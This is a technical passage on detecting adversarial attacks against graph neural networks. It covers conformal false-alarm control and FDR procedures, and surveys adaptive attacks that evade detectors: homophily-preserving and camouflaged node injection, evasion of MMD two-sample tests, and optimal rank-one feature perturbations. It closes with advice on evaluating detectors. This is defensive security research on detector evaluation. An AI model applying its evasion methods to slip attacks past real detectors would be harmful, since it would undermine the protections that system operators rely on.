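Conformal calibration controls the false-alarm rate but doesn't make a weak score better at detecting attacks. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure, not the detector. For example, the neighbour-pair score has an AUC of 0.72 against Metattack on Cora. If its scores were roughly normal with equal variance for clean and attacked nodes, it would catch only about 21% of attacked nodes at an exact 5% false-positive rate.

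The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration inputs and the new clean input wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Separate molecules may be close to such draws, but nodes in one graph are not independent. Ennadir and colleagues leave node classification to future work.

Nodes can be exchangeable without being independent. *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (2023) shows that conformal prediction remains valid on a fixed graph if the scores don't depend on which nodes the defender uses for calibration and which for testing. Choosing the calibration nodes at random can meet this condition if the defender doesn't train the score on them in a way that treats them differently from the test nodes.

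New nodes are harder to handle, partly because a node that arrives late can link to all the earlier ones, which had fewer nodes to link to when they arrived (*Conformal Prediction*, 2024). New edges also change the representations of existing nodes, which makes their calibration scores outdated. *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) recomputes the scores on the updated graph, which is valid if the new nodes or edges are exchangeable with the old ones. That condition fails if newcomers behave differently from established users.

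*Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022) calibrates each new node only against nearby nodes. This allows for differences between parts of the graph, but on sparse graphs many nodes have no calibration nodes nearby. Another drawback for attack detection is that an attack on one node can also change its neighbours' scores.

### Few attacks among many nodes

Even when a detector's false-positive rate matches the rate its threshold was set for, nearly all of its alarms can be false. Suppose 20 of 10,000 nodes are under attack, and the detector has 80% recall at a 15% false-positive rate, which are about the rates Zhang and colleagues reported for their 2019 test against Nettack. It flags 16 attacked nodes and 1,497 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 95 is correct.

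For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.16%. That rate lies far into the tail, where a Gaussian threshold is least reliable. If the scores followed a Laplace distribution, a threshold set for 0.16% would raise about 77 false alarms instead of 16.

An operator may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the share of clean nodes flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the share of alarms that are false. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value among all $m$ nodes is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ nodes with the smallest p-values. *The Randomized BH Procedure* (2026) confirms that with conformal p-values, the expected share of alarms that are false is at most $\alpha$ if the clean test nodes are exchangeable with the calibration nodes.

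This requires a large calibration set and a strong score. To flag 20 of 10,000 nodes with $\alpha=10\%$, the procedure needs 20 p-values of at most 0.0002. A conformal p-value can't be smaller than $1/(q+1)$, so the defender needs at least 4,999 clean calibration nodes. If the scores are normal with equal variance, the detector in the example would catch only about one of the 20 attacked nodes at a false-positive rate of 0.0002, so the procedure would usually raise no alarm.

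## Can an attacker who knows the detector stay below the threshold?

Recall depends on what the attacker does, unlike the false-positive rate, which depends on clean data. Most of the recall figures so far come from attacks designed without considering the detector. They show that ordinary attacks change what the detector measures, but an attacker who knows what it measures may be able to avoid that change. A security test therefore needs an adaptive attacker, who optimises against the detector as well as the model.

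Early research on images showed that an attacker who knows the detector can evade it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defeated all ten published detectors it examined, including some based on MMD and principal components, typically by building the detector into the attacker's loss function. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then circumvented thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

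On graphs, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) reports adaptive attacks on seven defences. All seven were less robust than their designers had claimed, and an undefended GCN did better than some of them. Detectors may also be weaker against adaptive attacks than claimed, although these results measure robust accuracy rather than recall.

### Cheap directions

With a Gaussian detector, the KL divergence produced by a shift depends on the shift's direction. If an attacker moves the mean of a batch by $v$ and leaves the covariance unchanged, the divergence is $\frac12v^\top S^{-1}v$, where $S$ is the clean covariance. A shift of 5 gives 12.5 nats along a direction with variance 1, but only 0.125 nats along one with variance 100. The attacker would prefer the second direction, but only if shifting along it changes the prediction.

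For a linear classifier, we can calculate how cheap a useful shift can be. Suppose the attacker needs to change the difference between two class scores by $m$, and let $g$ contain the weight of each feature in that difference. The cheapest shift and its cost are

$$v^*=\frac{m\,Sg}{g^\top Sg},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac{m^2}{2\,g^\top Sg}.$$

The quantity $g^\top Sg$ is the variance of the score difference across clean nodes. The divergence an attack must produce therefore depends on how many clean standard deviations it has to move the score difference.

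For example, an attacker might need to change the weighted sum of two independent features, with variances 1 and 100, by 5. If the weights are 1 and 0, the smallest KL divergence that achieves this is 12.5 nats. If the weights are 1 and 0.1, moving either feature alone still produces a divergence of 12.5 nats, but moving the first by 2.5 and the second by 25 produces only 6.25. If both weights are 1, the minimum falls to 0.12 nats.

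A good classifier can make evasion easier when the detector fits one Gaussian to all nodes. Suppose the score difference is around 4 in one class and around −4 in the other, with a variance of 1 within each class. Across both classes, the variance is 17. Moving a group of nodes from 4 to the decision boundary at 0 then produces a divergence of 0.47 nats when measured against the global Gaussian, compared with 8 nats against the Gaussian for their true class. But the detector doesn't have access to the true class, and an attacker who can move the nodes to −4 makes them typical of the wrong class.

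A real model may not have a direction that makes evasion this easy. On GraphAny, for example, evading Kumar and Mishra's density test reduced attack success from 0.37 to 0.12.

### The strongest feature perturbation

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derive the feature perturbation that changes a GCN's scores the most under a relaxed version of the problem. They remove the nonlinearity, as Nettack's surrogate does, and allow any real-valued changes whose squares sum to at most $\gamma$. An optimal perturbation is then

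$$\Delta X^*=\sqrt\gamma\;u\,w_1^\top,\qquad u_i=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde d_i}{\sum_j\tilde d_j}}.$$

Here $w_1$ is the feature direction that the model's combined weights amplify most, and $\tilde d_i$ is the degree of node $i$ plus one. The matrix has rank one because all nodes move in the same direction and differ only in how far they move. A node with 15 neighbours moves twice as far as a node with 3.

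Mafi and colleagues also claim that the relaxed optimum is an upper bound on the effect in the original nonlinear problem, but this isn't true in general. One counterexample is a node with one feature $x$ and no neighbours, hidden weights of 1 and −1, and output weights of 1 and 1. Without the nonlinearity, the output is $x-x=0$ whatever the perturbation, but the nonlinearity makes it $|x|$, which a perturbation can change. The theorem therefore identifies a useful attack but doesn't bound what an attacker can do to a real GCN.

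The theorem doesn't involve a detector, so connecting it to how detectable each direction is requires an inference. The direction $w_1$ depends only on the weights, and clean features may vary a lot or very little along it. Suppose an attacker instead limited the total squared Mahalanobis length of the changes. Rescaling the features by $S^{-1/2}$ turns this into the original problem, with the weights $W$ replaced by $S^{1/2}W$. The optimum still has rank one and the same allocation by degree, but its direction now puts more weight on features that vary widely in clean data.

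A perturbation that moves every node in one direction can also be easier to detect for a defender who knows that direction. If the nodes of a graph the size of Cora-ML, with 16 features, move by an average of 0.1 standard deviations, the Gaussian KL divergence rises by 0.005 nats, about 1.5 times its standard deviation on clean inputs. In a test of the mean along the known direction, the same shift would be 5.3 standard errors if the nodes were independent. An attacker could cancel the shift in the mean by moving different communities in opposite directions, and the attack would lose little strength if few edges connect the communities.

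### Attacks on two-sample tests

*Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks on MMD and related tests. The attacker starts with two samples from different distributions, such as images of cats and dogs, and changes one sample slightly so that the test no longer finds a difference.

Their theory is weaker than their experiments, and one proposition can't be right as printed. It bounds how much small changes to each observation can alter the estimated squared MMD, and the bound shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. If that were true, a defender could always overcome the attack with a larger sample. But in the earlier comparison, a mean shift of 0.5 from $N(0,1)$ gave a squared MMD of 0.047. An attacker who can move each value by 0.5 can undo that shift and reduce the MMD to zero, whatever the sample size.

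The main theorem contains the same shrinking term. Its lower bound on recall falls as the attacker's budget grows, but this doesn't prove that recall itself falls.

The experiments show that an attacker who knows the tests can stay below the threshold, even when optimising against several at once. The table gives each test's recall before and after the attack, at a 5% false-positive rate. The learned kernel has the same form as the one Gao and colleagues used to detect adversarial images, and the robust kernel is a version trained on attacked samples.

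| Data | Gaussian kernel | Learned kernel | Six tests together | Robust kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blob (synthetic) | 1.00 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.13 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.19 |
| HDGM (synthetic) | 1.00 → 0.08 | 1.00 → 0.26 | 1.00 → 0.73 | 0.61 → 0.00 |
| Higgs (physics) | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.03 | 1.00 → 0.42 | 0.53 → 0.23 |
| MNIST (images) | 0.90 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.09 | 1.00 → 0.21 | 1.00 → 0.98 |
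| CIFAR-10 (images) | 1.00 → 0.28 | 1.00 → 0.19 | 1.00 → 0.43 | 1.00 → 0.91 |

MMD doesn't assume a Gaussian, but that didn't protect it here. Combining six tests raised recall, but the combined test reports a detection whenever any one of them rejects. Six independent tests at the 5% level would together flag 26% of clean samples, so part of the gain in recall may come from more false positives. Training the kernel against the attack worked very well on images but poorly on the other data.

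These attackers only had to hide a difference. An attacker targeting a GNN must also cause errors, and the two goals may conflict. When Gao and colleagues' adaptive attacker pursued both goals on images, fewer of the images fooled the classifier. Xu and colleagues also used continuous data, where an attacker can adjust every value slightly, so we can't infer from their results how easily an attacker could evade an MMD test by editing a graph.

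### Injected nodes that preserve homophily

Node injection gives an attacker more freedom, because there is no record of what a new node's features should be. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a linearised GNN, the best injection attack with an equal or smaller budget does at least as much damage as the best attack that modifies existing nodes and edges. But optimising the injection attack tends to make the injected nodes unlike their targets, so a defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes can stop most of the attack.

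They therefore add a term to the attacker's objective that rewards similarity between an injected node and its neighbours. The table shows the effect on TDGIA, an existing injection attack. The middle columns give the accuracy of the best homophily-based defence, and the last column gives that of a network that ignores the edges.

| Graph | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA, preserving homophily | Network without edges |
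| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.4% | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | 74.9% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| Computers | 93.2% | 88.3% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| Arxiv | 70.8% | 64.5% | 49.4% | 52.5% |

The defences almost completely stopped the ordinary attack on Cora and Citeseer. Against the attack that preserves homophily, ignoring the edges would have worked better than using the defences on all four graphs. Stronger defences that also used layer normalisation or adversarial training still reached 79.5% on Cora.

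Preserving homophily made the attacks slightly weaker against an undefended GCN. But averaged over all the models Chen and colleagues tested, it increased the damage in 29 of 30 comparisons and made no difference in the other. These results measure accuracy after pruning, not a detector's recall. However, an edge-pruning rule is also a threshold test, and the attack got past it.

### Camouflaged nodes

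Detectors that use more than the similarity between neighbours can still catch an attack that preserves homophily. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, tested five general-purpose outlier detectors on ogbn-products, a network of Amazon products. The detectors found 98% of the nodes injected by an attack called G-NIA, and 91% when the attack preserved homophily. Without a detector, G-NIA caused about 99% of its targets to be misclassified. Once the detectors had removed the nodes they flagged, only about 20% of the targets were misclassified, no more than on the clean graph.

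Tao and colleagues then train the attack to make the injected nodes and their surroundings resemble normal nodes and theirs. Their stated aim is to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, so the attack directly targets the kind of difference a distribution test measures. The table gives the share of targets misclassified after a detector removes the nodes it flags, averaged over the five detectors. The PGD attack optimises the injected features by gradient descent.

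| Graph and attack | Clean graph | Ordinary attack | Preserving homophily | Camouflaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ogbn-products, G-NIA | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.3% | 56.4% |
| ogbn-products, PGD | 25.3% | 37.1% | 32.2% | 43.0% |
| Reddit, G-NIA | 9.2% | 8.2% | 8.3% | 48.2% |
| Reddit, PGD | 9.2% | 12.2% | 12.9% | 43.7% |
| ogbn-arxiv, G-NIA | 30.2% | 29.2% | 33.7% | 34.3% |
| ogbn-arxiv, PGD | 30.2% | 30.6% | 52.5% | 54.3% |

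Camouflage helped the attacks most on Reddit, where the detectors had almost completely neutralised both ordinary attacks. It did little for G-NIA on ogbn-arxiv, where the camouflaged attack raised the error rate only four percentage points above the clean graph's.

The 56.4% for G-NIA on ogbn-products is well below the 99% without a detector. Some of the drop comes from nodes the detectors still caught, and some may come from the camouflage weakening the attack. The attacker also had a generous budget of one injected node per target, which increased the size of the graph by a fifth.

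Tao and colleagues measure camouflage with a Fréchet distance that compares only means and covariances. Like Gaussian KL, it misses any other difference between the distributions, so a low value doesn't prove that every detector would fail. The five detectors also weren't trained on camouflaged nodes. A defender who trained a new detector on such nodes might catch many of them, but the attacker could then adapt again.

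### Why matching clean data is harder on a graph

An attacker can change a pixel slightly, but an edge or a word in a binary feature vector is either present or absent, which limits the possible shifts. If words occur independently and a word appears in a share $p$ of clean abstracts, adding it changes the squared Mahalanobis distance by $(1-2p)/(p(1-p))$. This is 99 for a word found in 1% of abstracts and 0.8 for one found in 40%. The attacker can therefore add common words without raising the distance much, but these words may reveal little about a paper's field and so have little effect on its predicted class.

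Small budgets limit the attacker further. In Mafi and colleagues' tests on Cora, a single-target version of their attack changed the predicted class of 13% of targets by editing one word and 23% by editing five. Nettack changed 8% and 19.5% with the same budgets. An attacker with so few edits may need all of them to change the prediction, leaving none for avoiding detection.

An attacker also can't choose what a node's existing neighbours look like. In the earlier neighbour-disagreement example, linking a biology paper with two neighbours at (0.9, 0.1) to two physics papers pushed both scores over their thresholds. Linking it to two borderline papers at (0.5, 0.5) instead would lower prox2 from 1.17 to 0.29. If the GNN roughly averages the neighbours' log-odds, the target would end up at (0.75, 0.25), with a prox1 of 0.11. The attack would then evade both tests, but the GNN would still classify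 the paper as biology.

This protection is incomplete because the test compares predictions, while the GNN passes features between nodes. A paper with strongly physics-like text can have a borderline prediction if its own neighbours are in biology. Linking the target to such papers might change its class without creating much disagreement. How often this works depends on how many such papers the graph contains and how much their text influences the target.

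### How to report an adaptive evaluation

An adaptive evaluation should fix the threshold on clean data, then report the share of attempts that both cause an error and escape detection. Reporting the two rates separately is not enough, because if 60% of attempts cause an error and 50% escape detection, anywhere from 10% to 50% could do both.

The attacker should also be free to choose how much strength to give up. Suppose an evaluation of 100 targets gives these results.

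| Effort spent on evasion | Predictions changed | Changed and flagged | Changed and undetected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Moderate | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| High | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Testing only the first attack would give a recall of 95% on successful attacks, with four undetected errors. An attacker who tries all three would choose the second and cause 30 undetected errors. The detector is still useful, since without it the attacker could change 80 predictions. Jo and colleagues require a good noticeability measure to impose the same trade-off, forcing an attacker to accept either a weaker attack or a more visible one.

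The whole curve matters because defenders have different priorities. A bank, for example, might tolerate many weak attacks but no strong ones. Tao and colleagues report error rates after filtering, which is close to the measure in the last column because it includes only errors that remain after the detector has acted. Kumar and Mishra vary the penalty for detection but report attack success and AUC separately, so the share of attacks that both succeed and escape detection is unknown.

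The evaluation should also state the edit budget and what the attacker knows about the model, the clean reference and the threshold. It should state whether the attacker has seen the final version of the detector, since a detector retrained on evasive attacks faces an easier test if the attacker can't adapt to the retrained version. The perturbed graphs published with *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* can serve as a quick first check, but they can't replace an attack designed for the detector under test.

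An evasion attempt may fail only because the attacker's optimisation was poor. One way to check is to remove the limit on edits. An attacker who can rewrite a node's features and all its edges can copy a genuine node of another class, which should fool the classifier and usually pass the detector. If the attack still fails with unlimited edits, its failure with, say, five edits is not evidence that the detector is secure.
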